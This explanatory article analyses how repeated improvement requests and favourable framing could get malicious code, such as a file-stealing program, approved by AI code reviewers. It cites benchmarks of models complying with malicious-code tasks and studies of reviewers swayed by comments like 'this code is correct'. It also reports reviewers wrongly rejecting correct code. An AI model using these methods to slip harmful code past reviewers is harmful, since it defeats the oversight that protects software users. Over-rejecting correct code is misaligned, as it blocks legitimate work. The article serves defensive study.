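# How requests to improve malicious code can lead an AI reviewer to leave it in place

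## What an AI code reviewer does and why improving code is not judging it

An AI code reviewer is a language model, often equipped with tools, that reads code or a proposed change to code and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. Software companies use these reviewers because programmers working with AI produce more code than their colleagues can read. The reviewers mostly look for mistakes, which may leave an opening for someone with malicious code, meaning code written to do harm, such as stealing data. That person can repeatedly ask a language model to make the code more robust, with error handling and safety checks, until a reviewing model reports no more problems, even though the code still steals the data.

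### What the reviewer receives and returns

Most software teams handle changes through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the main copy of the code. It contains the lines added and removed (the "diff"), a title and a description. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, a project's maintainers can require one or more approvals before a merge. The reviewer's decision, such as approve or reject, is called the verdict.

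GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, is a typical reviewer. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the product, the system combines the code changes with the pull request's title and body and any custom instructions the project has set, then sends them to a language model. Copilot then comments on particular lines, sometimes with replacement code that the author can apply in a couple of clicks. It can also look through the rest of the project for context. The custom instructions are plain-language notes about what to check. According to GitHub's user guide, Copilot reads them from the branch containing the proposed change, so developers can try out new instructions before merging them.

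Whoever writes a change supplies much of what the reviewer reads: the code, its comments, the title, the description and sometimes the guidance. Framing is what a reviewer learns about code from such descriptions, as distinct from what the code does.

Anthropic's reviewer is slower and more elaborate. In the version that Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation described in August 2026, several agents read a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. A further step checks each suspected problem against how the code behaves, to filter out false alarms. The remaining problems are labeled "Important" for a bug the author should fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue, or "Pre-existing" for a bug that the change didn't introduce. None of these labels is for code that works perfectly but should not exist. By default the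 review focuses on correctness, which Anthropic explains as bugs that would break production. A team can write its own rules, and Anthropic's sample rules do treat leaked data as important, but the leaks they list are accidental, such as personal details ending up in a log.

### How much now rests on the verdict

If an administrator allows it, Copilot's approval of a pull request can count towards the number required for a merge, just as a colleague's would. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced this option on 1 September as a public preview. The setting is off by default, and without it Copilot only leaves a comment, which does not count towards the required approvals. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and administrators can restrict its approvals to certain files.

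Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub in March 2026, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request. It posted no comments in 29% of its reviews, which GitHub considers a good thing ("Silence is better than noise").

Anthropic moved in the same direction within a year. In March, it said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By October, the team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was letting software make some of those decisions. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval, and open findings from the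 AI code review or a separate security review block the merge. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reported that in late November Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub.

Other companies have gone at least as far:

- Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a model that labels each pull request at the web-hosting company as high or low risk. The low ones get automatic approval.
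- Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, has an internal AI reviewer that approves clean code and blocks merges over serious problems.
- Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), had reviewed more than 535,000 changes by May 2026 and merged more than 331,000 of them, as Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report.
- PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for machine learning, now lets an AI reviewer approve its own maintainers' pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

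Surveys suggest these cases are not unusual, though the surveys' sponsors tend to sell products meant to solve the problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) covers a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders sponsored by the code review vendor CodeRabbit. In that survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites another survey, of 200 security and technology leaders, in which 40% picked the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge.

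Several of the automatic systems rely heavily on knowing who the author is. Vercel never auto-approves a first-time contributor. Meta checks a human author's role and on-call duties, and makes engineering interns wait 60 days. In May, PyTorch (2026) described its planned method as "predicated on trust of the author" and limited it to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question. These restrictions are sensible, and they mean the AI's verdict is used to separate easy changes from hard ones among people the company already trusts. The trust check is mostly what keeps out a hostile author, and it does much less good if someone else controls the trusted author's account.

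### Malicious code, vulnerable code and two kinds of error

Vulnerable code has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. Pogorelec gives the standard example of a search page that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, which lets the visitor alter the query. Making the database treat the search term as data fixes the flaw, and the page then does what its owner wanted all along.

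Fixing defects doesn't make malicious code safe, because its author intended the harm. If a reviewer fixes every bug in a program that steals passwords, the program will steal them more reliably. Code can be both defective and malicious, since a malicious insider may plant a vulnerability deliberately, but a reviewer looking for defects can still find it. Harmful code with no defects is harder for such a reviewer to catch.

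A reviewer can pass harmful or vulnerable code (a false negative) or flag harmless code (a false positive). Reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other, and companies differ on which they mind more.

OpenAI chose to spare its users false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted a somewhat lower share of real problems found in exchange for comments that developers trust, since people stop using a noisy tool. They want a comment to appear when it maximises this quantity:

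P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This reasoning seems sound for ordinary bugs. OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day in October 2025, so wrongly flagging 1% of harmless changes would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. For suspected malice, the formula could favor flagging the code or not, depending on numbers that nobody has published. Nearly all authors are honest, so the suspicion starts out with a tiny chance of being correct, and wrongly accusing a colleague of sabotage is a serious mistake. But catching a real thief could prevent enormous losses.

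Trębacz and colleagues add that many false alarms come from misreading what the user intended, and that a deployed reviewer "must avoid over-asserting intent". This is good design for honest users, but it makes malice harder to catch, because malice is a question of intent. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that AI-written code may contain vulnerabilities put there "accidentally or intentionally", and they caution against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

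Vercel made the opposite choice and tuned its classifier towards "high", because a false "high" leads to one unnecessary review, while a false "low" lets risky code ship unread. The classifier catches 92% of security-related changes and 93% of those affecting data integrity. However, if it can't quote evidence of risk from the code itself, it defaults to "low".

### Why fixing defects leaves the purpose alone

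For example, a program might collect private files from someone's computer and send them to a stranger. Its first version crashes when the connection drops, stops at the first file it cannot open, and keeps no record of what it did. A reviewer looking for defects might well reject it for these problems.

Suppose the author then asks a model to make the program more reliable. This is an improvement request, meaning a request to make existing code better without considering whether it should exist. The model adds retries for failed connections, a check that each file is readable, and a log. These changes address all the complaints, and the stranger gets more of the files than before.

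Adding error handling and input checks to a malicious program makes it better built but doesn't change the purpose that makes it malicious. A reviewer that looks mainly for defects has fewer objections as the defects are fixed, and if its rule is to approve code when it has no objections left, it will approve the program even without a trick or hidden instruction.

The purpose may not be visible in the code. A program that copies private files to a remote server could be a backup tool or a tool for stealing data, depending on who owns the server and whether the owner of the files agreed. A diff often contains neither fact, so the reviewer has to look elsewhere, and the nearest source is the author's description.

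The AI reviewer in RADAR, a system in use at Meta, classifies each part of a code change as a safe signal or a risk signal. The safe signals that Adams and colleagues list include added logging, added tests, updated documentation and "defensive programming" (code that guards against bad input and unexpected failures). The risk signals include bugs, performance problems, large structural changes and security vulnerabilities. To approve a change automatically, the reviewer must place every part of it in a safe category and have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A request to improve code produces very much the kinds of changes on the safe list.

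RADAR's low-risk signals apply to the change under review, which is reasonable because adding a log to a decent program is low-risk. They don't mean that RADAR lets malicious code through. If a change made the program send files to a new destination, the reviewer would assess that new behavior separately, and any risk signal would send the change to a person. Still, the list shows that a large company counts polish as a sign of safety when it decides which changes can merge without a human reader.

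The published safety figures don't settle the matter either. Engineers at Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Some of that gap exists because RADAR selects low-risk changes. More importantly, both measures depend on something visibly going wrong, so a program that quietly copies files and never crashes would affect neither until somebody noticed it. Vercel reverted none of 671 changes that skipped human review, but that result has the same limitation.

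Human review is a weak benchmark here too. Before Vercel automated anything, people had approved over half of the pull requests in that repository without comment. During the trial, the only rollback involving an incident came from a change that the classifier had marked high risk and a person had then approved.

Polishing the code might not even help an attacker. Tidy code is easier to read, so sensible names and a log that records each file sent could make the theft more obvious than it was in the messy version, and a language model is able to recognize data theft. The mechanism is a prediction about how reviewers behave, and only experiments can show whether it is correct.

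### Three questions for the evidence

Developers now write a lot of legitimate software through repeated rounds of review and improvement. Wang writes that on the Claude Code team, Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before a human looks at them. GitHub offers a button that sends Copilot's review comments to a Copilot agent to fix. A request for better error handling, followed by another review, therefore looks routine.

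Whether the loop also works for malicious code depends on three things that are easy to run together.

**Will a model improve malicious code when asked?** If models recognised the code's purpose and refused, the attacker would have to polish it by hand, which would be slower but possible for a competent programmer.

Testing whether polish changes a reviewer's verdict requires comparing versions of code that do the same thing but differ in how they look or in what the reviewer learns about them. If the verdict stays the same, an assistant's willingness to polish the code helps the attacker little.

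Repeated reviews give malicious code more chances to pass, even if the reviewer becomes no more lenient. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain piece of malicious code 5% of the time, and each review is independent of the last. The chance that it misses the code at least once in ten reviews is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real reviews by one model are unlikely to be independent, since it will tend to catch or miss the same things each time, so the true figure could be much lower. If the reviewer were becoming more lenient, the 5% itself would rise from round to round, perhaps because the reviewer sees its earlier complaints resolved and takes that as reassurance.

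No public study appears to have measured the whole loop, from a malicious program through rounds of requested improvements to a reviewer's final approval. Adams and colleagues give the best documentary support for the mechanism, but they did not test it against hostile authors. The rest of the evidence covers only parts of the loop and comes from experiments on single steps, an October 2026 test of AI reviewers over several rounds, and the November 2026 breach of the to-do-list app Todoist. Multiplying success rates from separate experiments would not reliably give a rate for the whole loop, because a reviewer's chance of missing the malicious code in the final version may depend on which model improved the program and what the reviewer had already seen.

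## What models do when asked to work on code instead of judging it

For the loop to work, a model first has to agree to work on malicious code. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for this question, suggests that models are much more willing to do so when the user already has the code. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several small open models, on 473 prompts. The models refused 40.36% of requests to write malicious code from a description, but only 11.52% of requests to complete or translate malicious code the user supplied.

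The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the percentages are outdated. The gap between them still matters, because someone who asks for an improvement also supplies code.

### Why supplied code met fewer refusals

Chen, Ning and colleagues turned some of the malicious code they found on GitHub into written descriptions. Of these, 80 named the malicious purpose with words such as "virus" or "attack", and 102 described the behaviour without such words. Another 100 included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. For the code tasks, 100 prompts asked the model to fill in a missing piece of a malicious program, and 91 asked it to translate a whole one into another programming language.

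GPT-4 sorted the answers into refusals, compliance and unclear cases. Two authors checked 269 of its labels. GPT-4 had correctly labeled all 60 refusals but had also labeled five other answers as refusals, so the published refusal rates may be slightly too high.

Every model refused less often when it received code instead of a written description. GPT-4's refusal rate fell from 53.90% to 8.90%. The rate for Llama-2-13B, which refused the most written descriptions, fell from 68.79% to 19.37%.

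Chen, Ning and colleagues suggest that this happens because code is more abstract and complex than ordinary language. They argue that a model needs more effort to understand code and so gives less attention to safety. They also think that long prompts distract the model. Their data support this explanation only weakly.

Their evidence on length is a table that splits the refusals by the size of the prompt. The models refused 169 completion requests, of which 111 (65.68%) were among the shortest prompts and none were among the longest. The table's percentages add up to 100% across all lengths, so they are shares of the refusals and can't be refusal rates. If most of the prompts were short, most of the refusals would be too, even if length made no difference.

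The wording of the prompts seems to account for part of the gap. The 40.36% average includes prompts that named the malicious purpose, which the models refused 60.80% of the time. They refused 28.43% of the prompts that described the program without naming that purpose. That rate is still well above the 11.52% for requests to complete or translate a program, but the comparison is fairer because those requests didn't name a malicious purpose either.

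Refusal rates also differed between the two code tasks, at 15.36% for completion and 7.29% for translation. Complexity doesn't explain the difference. Both tasks used the same malicious programs, and the gaps in the completion version averaged only 3.8 lines, so the code was about equally hard to understand. Most completion prompts included a comment describing what the missing code should do, and that plain description may have set off some refusals. The models may also have been more cautious about writing new harmful code than about reworking existing harmful code.

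Another 2024 benchmark, RedCode, suggests the opposite. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that RedCode gave coding agents the same risky instructions in ordinary language and as code, and that the agents rejected the ordinary-language versions less often. Because it used matched versions, RedCode is the better test of whether code itself makes a model less likely to refuse. However, it mostly asked agents to carry out risky operations rather than work on a malicious program.

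The gap may exist because the older models reacted to a stated harmful purpose, which a request to translate a file doesn't include. The presence of code is probably not the main reason. A request to improve malicious code resembles a translation request, because the program is already complete and the user wants the same behaviour in a better form. This suggests that few of these models would have refused to improve the code, but Chen, Ning and colleagues didn't test that.

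### What later benchmarks measured

Nobody seems to have tried it since, either. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen public collections of prompts, released between 2023 and 2025, that test whether models refuse to produce malicious code. Only RMCBench and part of RedCode fall into their category for prompts that supply existing code "to be completed, translated, or modified", and they describe no collection that includes requests to improve malicious code. The nearest is ASTRA, whose 1,995 prompts include a branch called "Payload creation / modification" (a payload is the part of an attack that does the damage), but they report no separate result for modification.

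JAWS-Bench, from October 2025, is the best available update on the completion task. It tested seven models as coding agents on malicious projects with parts missing. The attacks succeeded about 71% of the time in single-file projects and 75% in multi-file projects. In the multi-file projects, 32% of the results were attack code ready to deploy. When agents started from an empty project and a written request, they accepted 61% of the attacks. An attack can hardly succeed unless the agent goes along with it, so agents were apparently more compliant when they had malicious code to build on. This comparison is rough, because the requests differed between the conditions.

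MOCHA, another of the thirteen collections, splits a malicious goal into innocent-looking requests and spreads them over a conversation. This lowered one model's refusal rate by 54.1 percentage points. An improvement loop also consists of requests that look innocent one at a time, but the model sees the malicious program from the first turn, which ought to make it easier to recognise.

Comparing refusal rates across these collections makes little sense because the requests asked for different things. In MalwareBench, 29 models refused 60.93% of plain requests for malicious code, and 39.92% once the requests included jailbreaks. In CIRCLE, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of requests to run code that would use up a computer's memory, processor time or disk space. That lower rate doesn't mean that o4-mini was less safe than the models in MalwareBench. The collections also used different methods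 to decide what counted as a refusal, and none of the thirteen came with a standard measure of how well independent people agreed on which responses were refusals.

Some collections also mix requests for working malware with requests for knowledge about security. Young and Moody's companion paper, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), points out that a single refusal rate then hides which kind of request a model refuses. A model that refuses to write malware but explains cryptography could get the same score as one that does the reverse.

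Newer models seem to refuse far more often. *Claude Code*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's Claude models, lists results from a test of malicious requests in a setting similar to the company's coding agent. Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94%, even though only Sonnet had an extra reminder attached to its file tool. Mythos Preview also completed fewer of the harmless and ambiguous tasks, 92.75% against Sonnet's 97.47%.

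Anthropic describes a similar trade-off in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests. Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but turns down more legitimate ones. It also tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. This could help against requests to improve malicious code, although a dishonest user can lie about the purpose.

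None of these newer results includes a separate figure for improving malicious code. High refusal rates at one company would also help only partly, because someone could use any model that accepts the request, including an older one, to improve the code, even if a different model will review it.

### What repeated improvement does to ordinary code

Once a model agrees to help, it may be asked to improve the code over several rounds. The available studies of how this changes code use harmless programs, where the concern is that the model will add vulnerabilities by accident.

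In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that they had checked for vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to revise each program ten times, feeding each new version back in without human edits. They repeated this with four kinds of request: for speed, new features, better security, and unspecified improvement. They examined the resulting 400 versions by hand and with static analysis tools, which check code by rules without running it.

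They found 387 vulnerabilities. Early versions had about 2.1 each, while those from the last three rounds had 6.2. When the code's complexity rose by 10%, the number of vulnerabilities rose by about 14% on average. The study's best-known figure, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, appears only in the abstract, without the counts behind it.

The requests for better security did the least damage, but only 27% of those rounds produced a net improvement in security. Most of the improvements came in the first three rounds and consisted of input checks, error handling and fixes for obvious memory problems. In later rounds the model introduced subtler flaws, often by misusing cryptography or adding unnecessary layers of protection.

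The design makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. The programs started with no known vulnerabilities, so the count could only stay at zero or rise. For the same reason, there was little to fix in a security-focused round, and the 73% of rounds without a net gain may include many that did no harm.

Shukla and colleagues also noticed that the code generally looked more sophisticated after each round, even as vulnerabilities built up. They warn that this "potential illusion of improvement" could lead developers to trust bad code, and they recommend no more than three rounds in a row without a human review. They didn't test whether developers or AI reviewers are misled in this way. Error handling and input checks were signs of progress in the early rounds, so a reviewer would have some reason to find them reassuring, but they also make malicious code more reliable.

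A second experiment found the same problem in a larger set of programs. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o revise 24 small Python and Java programs in 96 chains of ten revisions each. By the tenth round, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than the original program. Even when GPT-4o was asked to improve security, the code got worse in 28.6% of the chains.

| Request | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Chains that got worse in Chen, Bian and colleagues |
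|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Speed | 124 | 38.2% |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 44.5% |
| Security | 38 | 28.6% |

Both studies found that requests for features did the most damage and requests for security the least. The percentages in the last column are probably approximate, since they average 41.0%, not 43.7%, and none matches a whole number of chains out of the 24 in each group.

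The 43.7% counts minor flaws as well as serious ones. A further test counted only critical and high-severity flaws, and the share of chains that got worse was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These models are newer than GPT-4o, but the stricter count may explain much of the difference.

Other studies found that repeated revision can help, especially when the model gets specific feedback. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) had five open models write programs for 1,404 tasks and revise them three times. Before each revision, the model received a list of the flaws a scanner had found. The share of programs that passed the scanner rose from 70.74% to 79.43%, with most of the gain in the first round. About 30% of the programs were insecure at first, so they had plenty of room to improve, unlike those in Shukla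 and colleagues' experiment. But the same scanner provided both the feedback and the final score, so some revisions may have satisfied the scanner without making the code safer.

The measured rate of damage also depends heavily on how researchers count it. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) followed 5,968 repair histories of cloud configuration files, the code that sets up servers and storage. In 13.8% of them, a security check that had passed in one round failed in the next. But one check can apply to several parts of a configuration, so a new failure might come from a part the model had just added. When they counted only checks that had passed everywhere and then failed everywhere, the share fell to 3.3%. This stricter method can miss real damage to one part, so the true figure may lie in between. The average pass rate rose from 73.2% to 83.1% by the third round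 and barely changed afterwards.

Repeated improvement therefore doesn't reliably ruin code. It works better when the model knows exactly which flaw to fix, and most of the benefit comes in the early rounds. It is more likely to do damage when the request is vague or adds features, and when nobody checks what the model removed.

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested thirteen current models and found that security improves with capability. The leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark based on real software projects. Kadam also found that, for the same number of model calls, asking a model to refine its own answer or adding a second model as a reviewer generally did no better than generating several answers and choosing the best with an automatic ranking.

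Kadam also found that when a model revised code to satisfy a static analysis tool, the tool reported fewer problems, but a language model judging the same code rated it lower. This held for every model tested. Fixing the problems one checker reports can thus produce code that does better with that checker and worse with another. Someone who revises malicious code until a reviewer stops objecting is also responding to only one checker, so a second reviewer that looks for different things might still object.

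### How outside checks can hold a revision in place

Chen, Bian and colleagues wanted to prevent the damage they had measured. Telling the model to keep the code secure hadn't been enough, so they built a system that decides whether to accept each revision. It works as follows:

1. One agent lists the program's existing safeguards. It looks for functions whose names suggest validation or login checks, and for code that stands between a user's input and a sensitive operation such as a database query. It also adds general rules for the type of program.
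2. A second agent writes the revision and has to respect that list.
3. The system runs the program's tests, and the revision must pass all of them.
4. A static analysis tool compares the revision with the previous version. If C is the number of critical findings and H the number of high-severity ones, the revision must satisfy (C + H)new − (C + H)old ≤ 0. The overall risk score per thousand lines must not rise beyond a small tolerance either.
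5. The system rejects the revision if it adds or deletes too many lines.
6. Finally, the system checks that the safeguards are still there. If a critical one is missing, it rejects the revision outright. The loss of a slightly less important one leads to another attempt, and minor losses only produce a warning.

When a revision fails but can be repaired, the second agent gets a report on what went wrong and tries again. If the agent runs out of attempts, the system keeps the last accepted version. The system also turns repeated failures into advice for later rounds, such as "don't delete functions whose names contain 'validate'".

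The last check was included because static analysis can miss the removal of a safeguard. In one case, the model was asked to simplify a program and deleted a function that validated user input. The scanner reported nothing new because the database query still followed the usual safety rule, but the program had lost a layer of protection.

Chen, Bian and colleagues measured such hidden losses by having Claude Opus 4.5 compare the security of the first and last versions of each program. When GPT-5-Nano made the revisions without protection, 12.5% of the chains had more hidden security problems at the end than at the start. The full system cut this to 2.1%, and the scanner found no increase in serious vulnerabilities in any chain.

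The scanner alone gave a worse result (20.8%) than no protection. Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that a model may take a clean scan as proof of safety and then attempt larger changes. But the total amount of code changed was almost the same with and without the scanner, which doesn't fit that explanation. Judging by the percentages, there were also probably only 96 chains per method, so the difference would be 20 chains against 12, which could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that scanning alone didn't solve the problem.

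The protection had a drawback, since the agents completed only 77% of the requested tasks, and 66% without the advice from earlier failures. The programs averaged only 124 lines, and another language model judged them for hidden problems. The system may work less well on large projects, where important safeguards are spread over many files.

A system like this could help against an attacker who contributes to a legitimate project and removes a safeguard while claiming to simplify the code. The system would have a trustworthy original to compare with, so it would detect the removal of a critical check.

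It would do much less against a program that was malicious from the start. All the iteration experiments began with tasks or programs that had a legitimate purpose, so preserving it was fine. If the original program stole files, its tests would check that the files reached the thief's server, and a more reliable version would pass them. Better error handling would give the scanner nothing new to report, and modest edits would stay within the size limit. The list of safeguards might even protect the theft, because it also records how public functions work so that revisions don't break them.

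## How the look of code changes a model's verdict

Several teams have tested whether a model's verdict changes when code looks different but does the same thing. They asked models whether ordinary programs were correct, not whether the programmer meant harm.

### Six changes that leave the behaviour alone

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) started with human-written answers to beginner programming-contest problems. They chose 200 problems in each of five languages, took one correct and one wrong program for each problem, and removed all the comments. They then gave six models the problem and one program at a time, and asked whether the program solved the problem.

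Next, Moon and colleagues changed each program in one of six ways:

- **Authority:** a comment implies that an expert wrote the code.
- **Self-declared correctness:** a comment says that the code is correct.
- **Variable change:** random strings of 24 letters replace the variable names.
- **Reverse authority:** a comment implies that the author is a beginner.
- **Misleading task:** comments describe the program as doing something it doesn't do.
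- **Illusory complexity:** the program gains a function that it never uses.

None of these changes affects what the program outputs, so a model that went only by behaviour would give the same verdict every time. No model did. The two changes with the largest effects were the claim of correctness and the misleading description, shown here for Java:

| Model | Programs | Accepted with no comment | Accepted with claim of correctness | Accepted with misleading description |
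|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 86.5% | 91.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 36.7% | 49.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correct | 82.7% | 89.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Wrong | 28.8% | 42.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct | 61.7% | 79.3% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong | 15.2% | 34.5% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Correct | 54.8% | 79.9% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Wrong | 22.0% | 42.0% | 14.0% |

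The study's best-known result is that GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 26.7 percentage points on correct Java programs with a misleading description. The drop reflects good code that it wrongly rejected. The results for wrong programs are more relevant here. A single comment claiming the code was correct more than doubled the share of wrong Java programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted.

That comment also made Claude accept more correct programs, by almost the same amount. Claude had lowered its standard for accepting a program, but it could still tell correct programs from wrong ones about as well as before.

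Random variable names also made models more lenient in 80% of the cases tested, even though people find such names harder to read. Claims of expertise had little effect, while claims of inexperience nearly always made models stricter, by about 5 or 6 points. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect. But when Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to each Python program, Gemini accepted 53% of the incorrect programs, up from 37%. The additions made the programs more than five times as long, so length alone may explain the change.

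Larger models weren't reliably harder to mislead. Misleading descriptions shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average, compared with 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but claims that the code was correct affected the smaller of two Llama models slightly more.

Moon and colleagues tried having Gemini write test cases before judging the Python programs. This halved the average shift on wrong programs, from 8.4 points to 4.1, though they describe the benefit as modest. But Gemini then accepted only 64% of the unaltered correct programs, down from 80%, and a claim of correctness still made it accept 6.7 points more of the wrong ones.

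Models probably rely on names and comments because these are usually accurate. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the variable and function names in programs with names from unrelated programs. The models' answers often shifted towards what the borrowed names suggested. Shen and colleagues tried prompts and extra training, but neither removed the effect. It was smaller when the nearby code was enough to answer the question without the name.

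The type of question may also affect how much the look of code sways a model. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that when models had to predict a program's output for a given input, rewriting the program without changing its meaning mostly didn't affect their answers, with exceptions among frontier models. A model has to follow the code to predict its exact output, but it can rely more on the code's appearance when giving a yes-or-no verdict.

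### Labels outside the code

A reviewer also reads text about the code, such as a pull request's title. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the code the same and changed only the judging prompt. They asked models to pick the better answer in 5,352 pairs, each with one good and one bad answer to a coding problem. In each test they added a note meant to favour the first answer. One note called the first answer a refined version and the second an unrefined draft, which is similar to how someone might describe code after an improvement request.

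With that note, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the "refined" answer about 85% of the time on code-writing problems, whether or not it was the good one. Without the note, it picked the first answer about 58% of the time. The model was a poor judge even without the note. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was about 53% without the note and 52% with it, barely better than chance.

Qwen3-4B was more accurate, and the note raised its preference for the first answer by only about 10 points. The note had its largest effect on hard problems. When the bad answer was labeled as refined, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17.8 points on hard repair tasks, compared with 2.2 points on easy ones. A judge seems to rely more on a label when the code provides less evidence.

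The third judge was a GPT model that Zhao and colleagues don't identify further. Labeling the good answer "refined" raised the model's accuracy from 80% to 89% on code writing and from 83% to 93% on code repair. To save money, they tested GPT only with the good answer first, so their results don't show how often the label would have led it to pick a bad answer.

An attacker couldn't assume that every favourable description would help, because some backfired. When a note credited the good answer to a well-known model, GPT chose it less often on test-writing problems (63%, down from 77%). A note calling the good answer longer and more detailed also counted against it.

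Newer models have overcome at least one of these weaknesses. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the same bias tests on judges from 2024 and 2026, using general questions that included some code. The 2026 language models hardly changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed, but other irrelevant cues still affected them.

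### Reviewers that reject correct code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that reviewers can be too strict, the opposite of the problem discussed so far. Jin and Chen gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both, plus a fix if the answer was no.

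The models rejected many correct programs, especially with the third prompt, which asked them to explain and fix the code as well as give a verdict. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 73.2% with the third prompt, but the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero.

Nearly half of the wrongful rejections were for alleged logic errors, often without an example of the program failing. Another 14% were based on requirements that the model had made up. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

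Verdicts were worse when the prompt also asked for an explanation. These prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. The request for a fix may also have suggested that the code needed fixing.

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested how the order of reasoning and verdict affects accuracy on code that describes computer chips. For three models that normally gave short answers, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to give a verdict and then trace the code step by step didn't help. When they were told to trace the code first, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs.

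*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six current models. Farrag also checked the benchmarks and found serious faults. The tests for the largest one never ran, and its 533 pairs of programs covered only 91 different tasks. Of the 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model rejected when asked to explain and fix, 77 had real defects, although some of these defects appeared only with extreme numbers.

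The average share of correct programs that models rejected therefore depends heavily on the labels:

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels, with Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, labels corrected after further checks | 3.7% | 5.9% |

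The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected. Even so, the effect in current models is much smaller than Jin and Chen reported, though it persists. It also seems to shrink as models improve. On the audited labels, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the share of correct programs rejected by 7.8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, but by only 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

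When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, though, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. They accepted only about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt.

Mahmud found a similar imbalance among twelve models reviewing chip designs. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. The models missed real bugs 28 times out of 504, and artificial bugs in the same designs 9 times. Mahmud suggests that the real bugs, which came from other language models, were harder to see because they were in code "generated to look right". That would fit Moon and colleagues' results, but the real bugs may also have been subtler.

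Running the code can correct some wrongful rejections. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if the two behaved the same or if the fix broke something. This cut the average rate of wrongful rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on one benchmark, but slightly increased the number of buggy programs accepted.

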